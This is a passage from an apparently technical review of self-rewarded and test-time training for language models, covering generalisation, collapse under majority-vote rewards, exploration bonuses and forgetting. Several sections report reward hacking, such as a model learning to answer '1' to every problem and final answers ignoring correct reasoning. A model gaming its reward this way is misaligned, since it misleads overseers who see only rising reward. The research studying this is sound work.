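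A gain on unseen questions is stronger evidence than a gain on the questions the model trained on, because the model has no stored answers to the unseen ones. Statisticians call learning transductive when it is aimed at one batch of unlabelled questions. This makes sense when the batch is the whole job, such as labelling an archive of photographs. But a model that stays in use will get new questions, and its score on the batch is a poor guide to how it will do on them.

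### From one problem to its neighbours

TTRL's models ended up well above the accuracy of their first votes, so the method does more than attach answers to questions. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, prove a result that helps explain this gain. They consider a model that is trained on a single question, with its own most common answer rewarded, and then reset before the next question. They assume that each update reaches the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty. Unlike He and colleagues' theorem, their proof doesn't assume that the majority answer stays the same.

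Let *p*₀(*a*) be the starting probability of answer *a*, *m* the most probable answer and *r* the reward. After one update,

*p*₁(*m*)/*p*₁(*a*) = [*p*₀(*m*)/*p*₀(*a*)] · e^((*r*(*m*) − *r*(*a*))/β).

A vote gives *m* at least as much reward as any other answer, so the exponent can't be negative and *m* keeps its lead. The penalty always compares the model with its original version, so the same argument applies in every later round. Real votes use a limited number of rollouts, so an unlucky sample could put another answer ahead, but this is rare when the lead is large. If *m* starts at 75% and the model writes 32 rollouts per round, *m* keeps its lead through ten rounds with at least 98% probability.

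Under these assumptions, training on a question alone almost never corrects a wrong majority answer, so corrections have to come from training on other questions. Kaya and colleagues limit their claim to isolated questions because actual updates to a neural network don't follow the formula exactly.

In the single-problem experiments described earlier, He and colleagues looked directly for such influence. Training a small model, with 1.7 billion weights, on any one of six problems led it to correct its answers to the same two unseen problems, even though the reward had mostly favoured wrong answers.

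All twelve pairs succeeded, but some should have failed if the effect depended on what the practice problem had in common with the test problem. It seems more likely that the model would get these two test problems right after almost any training with this reward, since He and colleagues already knew them to be correctable. A test on all of MATH-500 would show how many other problems improve, and how many right answers turn wrong.

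Kaya and colleagues provide a broader comparison using their method, SIMIT. It uses BAGEL-7B, a model that can both interpret and generate images. For each test question, the model writes a similar question, its answer and a description of an image that would make the answer true, and then generates the image. For example, it might choose the answer "three" and then draw three cups. Because the answer comes first, the model can make a correct example without being able to solve the test question. It then checks the image against the description and drops examples that it finds too easy or too hard.

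Kaya and colleagues measured the relative gain (an increase from 50% to 55% counts as 10%) and averaged it over 17 benchmarks. The average gain was 1.69% when they trained a separate adapter for each question and discarded it afterwards, and 6.39% when they trained one adapter on the examples for a whole benchmark. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on examples for other questions, although the two versions also had different training settings. One benchmark, OK-VQA, accounts for about 2.6 of the 6.39 points, because accuracy on it rose from 37.6% to 54.2%.

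Both versions prepared for the questions they later answered, but other experiments kept the test problems separate. SEAL learned to write study notes from 50 passages per round and improved on 200 new ones, and the models that checked their own Countdown solutions improved on 1,000 puzzles outside their training set. Fan and colleagues tested the 27-billion-weight model's edits to itself on 490 problems from the same pool as the practice problems. Eight of the 490 were reworded practice problems, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. All these results belong in the "same set" row, and SEAL and the weight edits also relied on answer keys.

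### Puzzles that each have their own rule

ARC puzzles are a harder test at this distance, because each one has its own rule. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, had models express the rule as a Python program. Their method, SOAR, repeats the following steps:

1. The model writes 3,000 programs for each puzzle and then makes 3,000 attempts to improve the promising ones.
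2. Software runs every program on the puzzle's worked examples and counts how many it gets right.
3. Software changes the puzzle to fit the program. If the puzzle calls for colouring the largest shape red and a program colours every shape red, the program is still a correct answer to another puzzle, in which every shape turns red. Failed attempts thus become correct training examples.
4. An optimiser fine-tunes the model on a selection of these examples, and the new version starts the next round.

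Pourcel and colleagues ran four rounds on 400 training puzzles with known answers, which also let them train the models on successful corrections of faulty programs. They then ran two more rounds on the 400 test puzzles without the answers. The figures are percentages of test puzzles solved.

| Model | Search without training | Trained on its own programs | Trained on programs from all five models | After two rounds on the test puzzles |
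|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

The middle columns are good evidence of generalisation within a set, because at that stage the models hadn't trained on any test puzzle. Each model gained two to nine points by learning from its own programs. Pooling the programs of all five models, from every round, added another five to 15 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from other models' work, so "self-improvement" describes the group better than it describes any single model. The 7B model in particular was learning from models two to 17 times its size.

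The models gained another three to five points, or 13 to 22 puzzles, after practising on the test puzzles (last column). More attempts alone would probably not have achieved this, since the untrained 7B model stopped benefiting from further search after about 5,200 attempts. But Pourcel and colleagues scored the models on the same puzzles the models had just practised on, so this gain belongs in the "same problem" row with TTRL's. The training signal was also better than a vote, because a program that fails a worked example is wrong however many other programs agree with it.

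Pourcel and colleagues say that SOAR could apply to other domains, but they tested it only on ARC. SOAR requires tasks where a program can be run and its output compared with examples. Much of software engineering meets this requirement, but essay writing and medical advice do not.

### Another mathematics benchmark

Zuo and colleagues tested whether TTRL's gains extend from one mathematics benchmark to others. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the questions from one benchmark, without the answers, then scored its most probable answer to each question on other benchmarks. They report substantial improvements on all of them and conclude that TTRL doesn't depend on overfitting, which is fitting the training questions so closely that the gains don't carry over to other questions.

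The test rules out the possibility that the model only memorised an answer to each question. It is weaker evidence that the model learned mathematics from the practice, because much of TTRL's gain with raw Qwen2.5-Math models seems to come from learning to answer and stop, which would help on any mathematics benchmark. This model also improved with random rewards. If training with random rewards on one benchmark raised its score on another by nearly as much as TTRL did, the votes would have contributed little to the transfer.

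He and colleagues found similar transfer with Qwen3-1.7B, a model from another generation of the Qwen family. After practising on 40 problems from AMC 2023, it improved on AIME 2024 as well as on AMC. The two contests are closely related, since students qualify for the AIME through the AMC. A larger experiment gives clearer evidence. They trained the same model with majority votes on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on AMC 2023 and two years of AIME. Early in training, it matched or beat a model trained with the true answers on all three tests, but its accuracy fell as training on the votes continued.

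This matters because the test questions were separate from the practice questions and because true answers are a demanding comparison. It is harder to say what carried over, because the same model also improved on AIME and AMC in the earlier experiment with 32 wrong majority answers, where it can't have learned correct solutions from the labels.

He et al. suggest that training on so few problems (32) causes only "localized overfitting", which leaves the model's general behaviour intact. That would explain why the training did no obvious damage elsewhere, but not why scores on other tasks rose. If the model had learned only isolated facts about those 32 problems, its AIME score should not have changed.

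The transfer is still useful if it gives users more complete, correct answers on new problems, whatever the cause. But the cause affects what to expect from further rounds of training, because gains from learning to finish answers stop once the model does so reliably.

### Beyond mathematics

Most of the available results show only whether self-training works in another subject when the model practises in that subject, not whether practice in one subject improves performance in another.

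Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points on GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, after training on GPQA itself, but gained 27 to 37 points from training on each of the three mathematics benchmarks. The loss amounts to about three of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, so it may be noise, but there was still no gain on GPQA to carry over to other tasks. The other five models in Zuo and colleagues' main comparison gained 1.2 to 4.9 points on GPQA, much less than most of their gains in mathematics.

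One likely reason is that GPQA is multiple choice with four options, so guessing scores 25%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 29.1%. When most of a model's answers are close to guesses, finishing more of them barely raises the score, and a vote among them is weak evidence of which option is right.

Kaya and colleagues ran TTRL on BAGEL-7B and their 17 image benchmarks, again training it on the test questions. They also tried voting over 32 answers without this training.

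| Domain | No training | Vote of 32, no training | TTRL | SIMIT, one adapter per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images (CIDEr, a score for similarity to human captions) | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Questions about photographs (%) | 64.6 | 64.7 | 64.9 | 69.4 |
| Science diagrams (%) | 86.4 | 86.8 | 86.6 | 87.6 |
| Documents and charts (%) | 78.4 | 78.4 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Mixed subjects (%) | 82.2 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 83.9 |
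| Average relative gain over 17 benchmarks | – | 0.41% | 0.59% | 6.39% |

TTRL gained hardly more than voting with unchanged weights, and took 75 times as long as answering the questions without training. This is close to a null result for majority-vote training outside mathematics, though it comes from one model, BAGEL, and from researchers with a competing method. BAGEL was already right most of the time on several of the benchmarks, and it gave short, direct answers, so there were probably few unfinished ones for training to fix.

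VizWiz is a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. BAGEL made a systematic error on it, often replying "unanswerable" to questions that had an answer. This reply won the vote in 99.2% of TTRL's training steps, so the training had almost no chance to correct the error.

Kaya and colleagues also adapted BAGEL for one benchmark and tested it on another. Adapting the model for the target benchmark itself gained between 6.4% and 7.2% in the three strongest versions of SIMIT. When the model was adapted for a different benchmark in the same domain, the average relative gain was 4.3%, roughly two thirds of the gain from adapting it for the target. When the two benchmarks came from different domains, the average fell to 0.5%, less than a tenth of the gain from adapting it for the target.

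These averages need some caution because SIMIT can either use its invented examples to change the weights or place them in the context, and the averages don't separate the two uses. The mixed-subject domain also includes the same test in English and Chinese, where transfer should be easy, and the science-diagram domain has only one benchmark, so it can't contribute to the within-domain average. Even so, the drop from 4.3% to 0.5% is what one would expect if most of the practice taught skills specific to one kind of question.

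The same question has practical importance for agents, because a company might hope that practice on one job would improve performance on the next. The methods described earlier don't test this. TT-SI restores the original weights after every request, so no improvement can carry over. Cursor's Composer keeps its updates and works on new code every day, so it does generalise to new examples of the same job. But its training signal comes from users, and the published results cover only coding.

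### A repair that carried over to images

The most distant transfer comes from Fan and colleagues' experiment with a damaged model. A 27B model repaired a damaged copy of itself using only mathematics problems in text. They then tested the copy on six image benchmarks, with 100 problems from each. Accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy. On ScreenSpot-v2, where the model has to click the right element of a screen, the damaged copy solved none of the 100 problems, the repaired copy solved 89 and the undamaged model solved 93.

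The repair worked better on images than on mathematics, the task it was developed for. In mathematics, the copy regained only 56% of the undamaged model's accuracy, possibly because solving a mathematics problem takes many more steps and the remaining damage has more chances to cause a wrong answer.

The wide reach makes sense given how Fan and colleagues had damaged the copy. They added noise to one matrix, which corrupted eight of the numbers that a middle layer adds to the hidden state. The copy used that matrix for every token, whatever the subject. In preliminary tests, noise of the same kind at a tenth of the strength had no visible effect, and at full strength the model solved nothing. Capping the extreme values removed a fault that had caused failures on both text and images.

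The repair generalised in the sense used here, because it improved performance on tasks that played no part in developing it. But the copy learned nothing about images. It is reasonable to call this new learning only if the updated model beats the undamaged original on the new task. The undamaged model could already do these tasks, and over the six benchmarks the repaired copy did them somewhat worse.

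This distinction also applies to undamaged models. If a raw model doesn't stop when it has an answer, that fault affects many tasks, so any training that removes it will seem to generalise widely. The range of improved tasks is therefore weak evidence of how much the model has learned, since learning a new fact about chemistry may help only with chemistry.

The 27B model's most successful edit to its own undamaged weights, which gained 6.6 points in mathematics, could also have a wide effect. If the edit makes older information fade faster, as the model's output suggested, it might help the model finish a mathematics answer but hurt its performance on tasks that depend on the start of a long document. Only a test on such tasks would show which effect is larger.

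### What a decisive test would need

In a convincing experiment, researchers would let a model practise on one unlabelled set, stop at a point chosen in advance and freeze the weights. They would then test it on new questions at every distance on the scale. The questions should be newer than the model's original training data, so it can't have memorised them. At each distance, the model's score before practice should be well above chance and well below 100%, to leave room for a measurable gain or loss.

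The choice of comparisons matters as much as the choice of questions. The original model should have a suitable prompt and enough tokens to finish nearly all its answers. Otherwise, gains from fixing a bad set-up could be mistaken for learning. A second copy should train on the same questions as the self-trained model, but with random rewards. If the self-trained model beats both on a new subject, it has learned something from its own answers that carries over. A third copy, trained with the true answers, would show how much transfer was possible. Reporting how many answers finished and how many of those were right would also help, because a single accuracy figure combines the two.

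Small transfer effects require large tests. Suppose both versions of a model answer the same *n* questions once, and a share *c* of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The standard error of the difference in accuracy, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is about

√(*c*/*n*).

If 20% of the answers change, the standard error of the measured gain is 8.2 percentage points on the 30 problems of AIME, 2.0 on 500 questions and 1.0 on 2,000. A true gain of two points would be undetectable on AIME, and detecting it clearly would take about 2,000 questions. Sampling several answers per question reduces the number of questions needed. Fan and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance, sampled eight answers to each of 490 problems, and could just detect a gain of 1.1 points from one of their edits (*p* = 0.038).

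The experiment should also cover several model families, because Qwen models have responded unusually well to rewards that carry no information. It should report every benchmark, including those on which the model got worse. With 20 benchmarks and no real effect, about one would be expected to show a "significant" gain by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

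## Why the model's own reward stops tracking correctness

Whether self-training helps can depend on when it stops. In He and colleagues' majority-vote run on about 17,000 mathematics problems, the model's own reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. A model collapses when its true performance drops while its own reward rises or stays high. Someone without an answer key sees only the reward, so a collapsing model seems to be still improving.

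### A run that ends in one answer to everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues gave an early and clear demonstration that a model's own reward can stop tracking correctness in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Their method, self-rewarded training, is nearly the same as TTRL, published a month earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of problems, with 32 rollouts for each of 16 problems per step, and tested it on recent AIME and AMC problems outside those sets.

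| Training set | Number of problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIME competitions up to 2023 | 919 | About as good as training with true answers, over ten passes |
| MATH | 12,000 | About as good at first, with a collapse after more than two passes |
| DAPO, a harder set of competition problems | 17,398 | A peak after 400 to 600 steps, then collapse |

The model's accuracy peaked at about twice its level before training, whichever set it had trained on. On DAPO, the peak was 75% of the accuracy eventually reached by training with true answers. Then the average reward jumped towards its maximum, the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply, and accuracy on the test problems fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered "1" to every problem. For example, it wrote the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1 when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, where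 the correct answer is eight.

A model that works through each problem and reaches its most common answer in 80% of rollouts earns 0.8 on average, while a model that always says "1" earns the maximum reward of 1. Giving the same answer to everything is therefore optimal under this reward, as Shafayat and colleagues conclude. A model that gave the right answer every time would also earn 1, so the outcome depends on which of the two strategies is easier to reach by small changes to the weights.

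The reward also depends only on the final answer, so the answer can stop following from the reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model trained by majority vote working through a nested fraction. The model correctly found that the value was 109/33 and that the numerator and denominator add up to 142, then gave 0 as its answer. It could evidently still do the arithmetic, but training had taught it to ignore the result.

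### How right rewards become wrong ones

The scatter of wrong answers that keeps reward accuracy high at first disappears as training goes on. If the majority answer is wrong and has a share *f* of the rollouts, and the right answer has a share *c*, the share of correct rewards for that problem is

1 − *f* − *c*.

In the earlier example, with three 7s and one correct 5 among ten rollouts, 60% of the rewards are right. If training raises the share of 7s to 98%, at most 2% are right.

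If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had learned to always give its original majority answer to each AIME problem, its reward accuracy would have fallen from 92% to 37%, even though its answer accuracy would have risen. Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately therefore makes the reward less reliable but usually doesn't make the model less accurate on average. Accuracy could fall as far as it did on DAPO only if some majority answers also changed from right to wrong, so errors must spread from one problem to another.

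### The other "model collapse"

The term "collapse" has an older and better-known use. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) studied generations of models, each trained on data produced by the one before. Rare content disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 concerns a rare disease and each generation trains on 1,000 documents sampled from its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case the next model has no data about it to learn from.

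Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that much of this loss comes from discarding the original data. If each generation trains on the original documents as well as the generated ones, the documents about the disease stay in every training set.

The reply doesn't transfer easily to self-rewarded training, where the score itself is at fault. A collection of old documents doesn't contain the answers to new problems. Developers could mix in old problems whose answers they know, but rewarding the model for matching those answers would be an external reward. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far the earlier findings apply to reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning doesn't copy generated text in the same way.

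### Five rewards, three kinds of failure

He et al. compared majority voting with four other ways to compute a reward from a model's own output, training Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO and tuning the settings for each reward separately.

| Reward | What earns a high score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Predictions far from an even spread over all tokens | Slow decline |
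| Probability | A high probability for the whole text | Answers became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | A low average uncertainty per token | Repetition |

The way each reward is calculated explains the last three failures. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 90%, a text of 20 tokens has a probability of 12%, and one of 100 tokens about 0.003%. Shorter answers therefore score higher whether or not they are right.

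Averaging over tokens removes that penalty but rewards padding. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens has an average log-probability of −0.5. If the model adds 900 repeated, almost certain tokens with a log-probability of −0.01 each, the average improves to about −0.06. This average is the trajectory-level entropy reward that He and colleagues tested, and it led to repetition. They suggest that using the average log-probability would probably fix the probability reward's bias towards short answers, but it would replace that bias with repetition.

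The two slower methods also got worse, though neither collapsed within one pass through the data. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of rollouts and strength of the KL penalty, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined all the choices that had helped, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes. They take this as a sign of a fundamental limit. It is good evidence that tuning these settings isn't enough on a large set of problems, though the tuning experiments covered only one small model.

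Among the other models, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and the raw Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, while a Qwen model of the same size that had already been trained on reasoning examples kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. He and colleagues propose using the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% to predict how much a model would gain from training with true answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more. They say this measure can be calculated without an answer key, but reward accuracy compares each reward with the one the true answer would give, so calculating it requires the true answers.

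### Why more problems can make it worse

One would expect more varied practice to make training safer. He and colleagues found the opposite. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on random subsets of DAPO, with 32 problems per step and 600 steps each time. Every run therefore included 19,200 visits to problems, spread over fewer or more of them:

| Problems in the set | Average visits to each problem | Outcome |
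|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

The experiments with the three smallest training set sizes were repeated with three random seeds. The model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. It also didn't collapse when trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023.

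He and colleagues attribute this to the local overfitting mentioned earlier. With few problems, the model can learn something specific to each one, but with many, the updates have to change how it behaves in general. In support, they report that the KL divergence after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

The KL figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. The divergence differs only by a factor of two between the healthy and collapsed models, and it may be partly a result of the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler reason for the stability of small sets. With only 30 problems, a model soon gives the same answer to each problem every time, and training effectively stops.

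Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this into a theory of why the number of problems matters. Suppose each of *N* problems has two possible answers, A and B. Let *zᵢ* be the log-odds that the model answers A to problem *i*. Ding writes

*zᵢ* = *uᵢ* + λ*v*,

where *uᵢ* affects only that problem, *v* affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, *v* could be a general preference for a certain number or for short answers. On average, training changes the log-odds at the rate

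(η/*N*) *F*(*zᵢ*) + ηλ²⟨*F*⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, *F* is the push a majority vote gives to a single problem, and ⟨*F*⟩ is the average push over all problems. The first term makes the model more certain of the answer it already prefers. It shrinks as *N* grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term pushes every problem towards the same answer and doesn't shrink.

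If half the problems lean towards A and half towards B, the pushes cancel and ⟨*F*⟩ is zero. Random sampling soon creates a slight imbalance. Ding shows that, with votes of three, this imbalance grows while the model gives its preferred answer to each problem less than 79% of the time, and shrinks above that level. The outcome depends on whether each problem settles on its own answer before the shared preference grows strong enough to overrule it. Having more problems slows the settling and gives the shared preference more time to grow.

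The theory gives a critical number of problems,

*N*c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[*F*\*/*F*(*a*)]),

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, *F*(*a*) is the push at the model's starting confidence *a*, and *F*\* is the largest possible push. In Ding's simulations, ln(1/δ) acts like a constant of about 2.6. If λ is 0.1 and the model starts out giving its preferred answers 62% of the time, the formula puts the critical number at about 500 (the simulations gave 536). At 70% it is about 1,900, and above 79% no number of problems causes collapse. The first figure is close to He and colleagues' 512 only by coincidence, since λ was a free choice, and other values moved the critical number from 60 to 8,740.

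Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the kind of network that language models use, trained to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. As with He and colleagues' model, more problems made collapse more likely. In one version, Ding designed the network so that a shared preference cancelled out, and it never collapsed. Collapse returned when Ding put an adjustable shared preference back in, and nearly every run collapsed when that preference was strong. This is good evidence that a shared preference causes collapse in this network.

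The theory is less useful for forecasting. Predictions based on the untrained network were on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that the theory predicted would be safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Nobody has yet shown that a single shared direction explains collapse in a large language model.

### From a fixed set to a stream of users' problems

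He and colleagues describe test-time training as a safe application of self-training because a user usually brings only a few problems at a time. Given the small-set results, that conclusion is reasonable for a model that trains on one small set, answers it and then returns to its original weights, but it doesn't extend to a model that keeps its updates.

On a small fixed set, training slows down once the model's answers to each problem agree with one another. Training on a stream of users' problems never reaches that point, since the model's answers to each new problem disagree and lead to another update. A service that trained on 40 new problems a day without resetting the model would pass 512 problems in 13 days. The 40-problem experiment by He and colleagues used the same problems at every step, so it doesn't show what would happen with a new set each day.

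The large training sets are more like a stream. With 16,384 problems, the model saw each one only about once and still collapsed. In Shafayat and colleagues' run on DAPO, accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had finished its first pass. A model can therefore collapse without seeing the same problems repeatedly.

A real stream might still be safer than these experiments suggest. Users ask about many subjects, and a preference for the answer "1" can't spread to questions whose answers aren't numbers. In Ding's theory, practice on one problem can also make the model more certain of its existing answers to others, and those answers can then settle faster than the shared preference grows. When this effect is strong enough, adding problems no longer causes collapse.

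A real stream could also be less safe, because safety depends on more than the number of problems. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Although the set was well below He and colleagues' limit of 128, the model mostly settled on the same letter for every question. A preference for one letter can earn the reward on all such questions at once, but a preference for one answer can't do this when the problems have very different answers.

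### When does exploration help?

Rewarding variety is one way to stop a model from settling on a single answer. Researchers call this exploration, and they usually choose its strength by trial and error. In a November 2026 analysis, Hwang and Hwang work out how strong exploration must be for a single problem.

They use "collapse" to mean that nearly all the probability goes to one answer, which is narrower than a fall in accuracy. Probability can concentrate this way while accuracy is rising, if the answer is right often enough. "Locking in" is a better name because it doesn't imply that accuracy falls.

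In the simplest case, the reward for an answer is the chance that another rollout agrees with it, and exploration pulls the model towards an even spread over *n* answers with strength *c*. Let *M* be the probability of the leading answer, and suppose the other answers are equally likely. The reward pushes the leading answer up with a force of

*M*(1 − *M*)(*nM* − 1)/(*n* − 1),

and exploration pushes it down with a force of *c*(*nM* − 1)/*n*. Besides the even spread, the two balance when

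*c* = *M*(1 − *M*) · *n*/(*n* − 1).

The right-hand side is largest at *M* = ½. With ten possible answers, this gives three regimes:

| Strength of exploration | Where training ends |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | One answer dominates |
| From 0.10 to 0.28 | Either one answer dominates or all stay equally likely, depending on the start |
| Above 0.28 | All answers become equally likely |

At an exploration strength of 0.20, for example, the model locks in if the leading answer starts above about 24%, and ends up giving that answer 76% of the time. If the leading answer starts lower, its lead disappears. Exploration is therefore more effective early, before one answer has taken a large share. But this form of exploration prevents locking in only by making the model choose at random, which does not favour the correct answer.

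A bonus for rare answers can do better. Suppose seven of eight rollouts agree and one differs. The majority answer earns 1 from the vote. If each answer also earns *c* times the logarithm of 8 divided by its number of rollouts, the odd one earns *c* ln 8 and the others earn 1 + *c* ln(8/7). The odd answer comes out ahead if

*c* > 1/ln 7 ≈ 0.51.

When nearly all the rollouts agree, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the majority's advantage. The bonus must be about three times as strong to undo a lock-in if it is added after this division instead of before it.

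Hwang and Hwang tested this by running TTRL with groups of eight on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that half of the initial majority answers were wrong. After 200 steps without the bonus, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had locked in on 66% to 79% of the problems that could show the effect. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division lowered this to at most 1.9% in six runs, while adding it after the division left it at 62% to 77%.

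The prediction held up well, but preventing lock-in had a cost:

| | Accuracy of a single answer (%) | Problems with a correct answer among 32 (%) | Accuracy when a separate model picks the best of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4 | – | 60.3 |
| TTRL without the bonus | 48.1 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| TTRL with the bonus | 36.5 | 71.0 | 56.9 |

The bonus kept more correct answers available, but it removed nearly all of TTRL's gain in single-answer accuracy. If a good judge chooses among 32 answers, the untrained model was the best of the three. The bonus would be more useful if the extra diversity led to larger gains later, but a run of 200 steps on these problems doesn't show that.

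Hwang and Hwang also prove that, for a single problem in isolation, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking. It can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing but can't make it the majority answer. Raising the sampling temperature changes only how fast the model settles on an answer, which fits He and colleagues' finding that tuning delayed collapse but didn't prevent it.

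Varied answers across problems do not guarantee accuracy either. In Ding's small network, a bonus for balancing the total numbers of A and B answers stopped the network from giving the same answer to every problem. Accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the task. A monitor that checks only whether the answers vary would have missed this failure.

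### Stopping early, or choosing easier problems

The most direct remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and checked the model's accuracy on them during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all of their test sets, so stopping there kept most of the gain on each. Those test sets were all mathematics, and a check on mathematics might not detect a decline in other areas. The method also requires known answers, and because it ends training, it is of limited use for a model meant to learn indefinitely.

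Another option is to take the votes once, from the original model, and never update the labels. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, this made training much more stable, with accuracy comparable to that of the usual method. A constant answer no longer earns the full reward, because the labels don't change when the model does. However, the original model's mistakes stay in the labels permanently.

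Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. One way to select these problems needs no answer key, because it keeps those on which the original model's answers agree most. Neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor a larger Qwen3 model collapsed in three passes, and accuracy came close to that of training on all of DAPO with true answers. This subset has about 5,800 problems, far more than 512, so training on a large set doesn't always lead to collapse. The result fits Ding's theory, in which problems the model is confident about resist a shared preference. But the reward soon neared its maximum, which left little to learn from, and Shafayat and colleagues say that collapse could still occur with longer training.

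### Taking the reward from a different view

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the reward harder to exploit by separating it from the answers it scores. In one version of Co-rewarding, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewords each question. The vote on the reworded question supplies the pseudo-label for the original, and the other way round. In another version, the labels come from a slower copy of the model. After each step, the software updates the copy's weights by

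new copy = α · old copy + (1 − α) · current model,

where α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99, the copy closes half of its distance to a fixed model in about 69 steps. At 0.9999 this takes nearly 7,000, so by the end the copy hardly moves.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-4B after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of the reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
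|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 | 4.6 |
| Majority vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| Reworded questions | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 | 10.6 |
| Slower copy | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 | 14.3 |
| Both | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 | 15.1 |
| True answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 | 20.6 |

The slower copy clearly beats the plain vote, but it trails the true answers except on GSM8K. GSM8K is a poor guide here. A model that solves 71% of MATH-500 should not fail three quarters of GSM8K's easier problems, so much of the gain there probably comes from fixing how the model presents its answers.

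Rewording was less reliable, keeping training stable on the MATH set but not on DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH questions may be easier to rephrase in varied ways. A more basic weakness is that a model that answers "0" to every question still earns the full reward, because its answers agree however the question is worded.

The slower copy makes this shortcut harder to reach, because the current model gets no reward for a new stock answer until the copy gives it too. The method remained stable on both training sets, and its labels became steadily more accurate, while the accuracy of the plain vote's labels fell almost to zero. When the copy was frozen, its labels hardly improved, and Qwen3-8B trained on DAPO scored 88.4% on GSM8K instead of 94.0%. Updating the copy therefore helps, but the copy eventually picks up the current model's errors too. The training curves cover only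 about 300 steps, so they can't show whether the method prevents collapse or postpones it.

### Learning from selected tokens

In entropy minimisation, an early mistake can cause errors in the rest of an answer, and training then makes the model more confident in all of it. *Future-Gain Guided Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* addresses this with FG-TTL, a method that trains only on tokens that make the following text more predictable. In a geometry problem, these might include the token that settles which quantity to calculate, but not a filler word. FG-TTL also makes smaller updates when the model is unsure. The paper reports that FG-TTL had the best average performance of the methods compared, over six benchmarks and three models.

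Training on fewer tokens should reduce the damage from unreliable ones. But text can become more predictable because the model has started on a wrong approach, and FG-TTL would then train on the token that caused the mistake. A good benchmark average also doesn't show that the method would stay stable over thousands of updates.

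## Forgetting and drift over a long series of updates

A model that keeps its updates can get worse even when every reward is correct. The same weights serve many skills, so a change that improves one skill can harm another. Losing earlier knowledge or skills through later training is called catastrophic forgetting.

### How a correct update does harm

Training on a new task moves the weights against that task's gradient, here written *g*new, which points in the direction that increases the error fastest. If *g*old is the same quantity for an old task, a step of size η changes the old task's error by about

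−η (*g*old · *g*new).

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of its error is *g*new = (3, 1) on the new task and *g*old = (−2, 1) on the old task, and the learning rate is η = 0.01. One gradient step on the new task lowers that task's error by 0.1 but raises the old task's error by 0.05, even though nothing is wrong with the example the model learned from. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the old task improves as well.

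Collapse has a different cause from forgetting. The model that ended up answering "1" to every mathematics problem was rewarded for agreement, whether or not the answer was right. A model that forgets might correctly learn today's passage about a bridge and then fail questions about yesterday's passage on a volcano. A better reward would have prevented the collapse, but it would not prevent this forgetting. The two also need different tests, since collapse lowers accuracy on the task being trained, while forgetting can go unnoticed there because accuracy on the new task is still improving.

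### SEAL's eight passages

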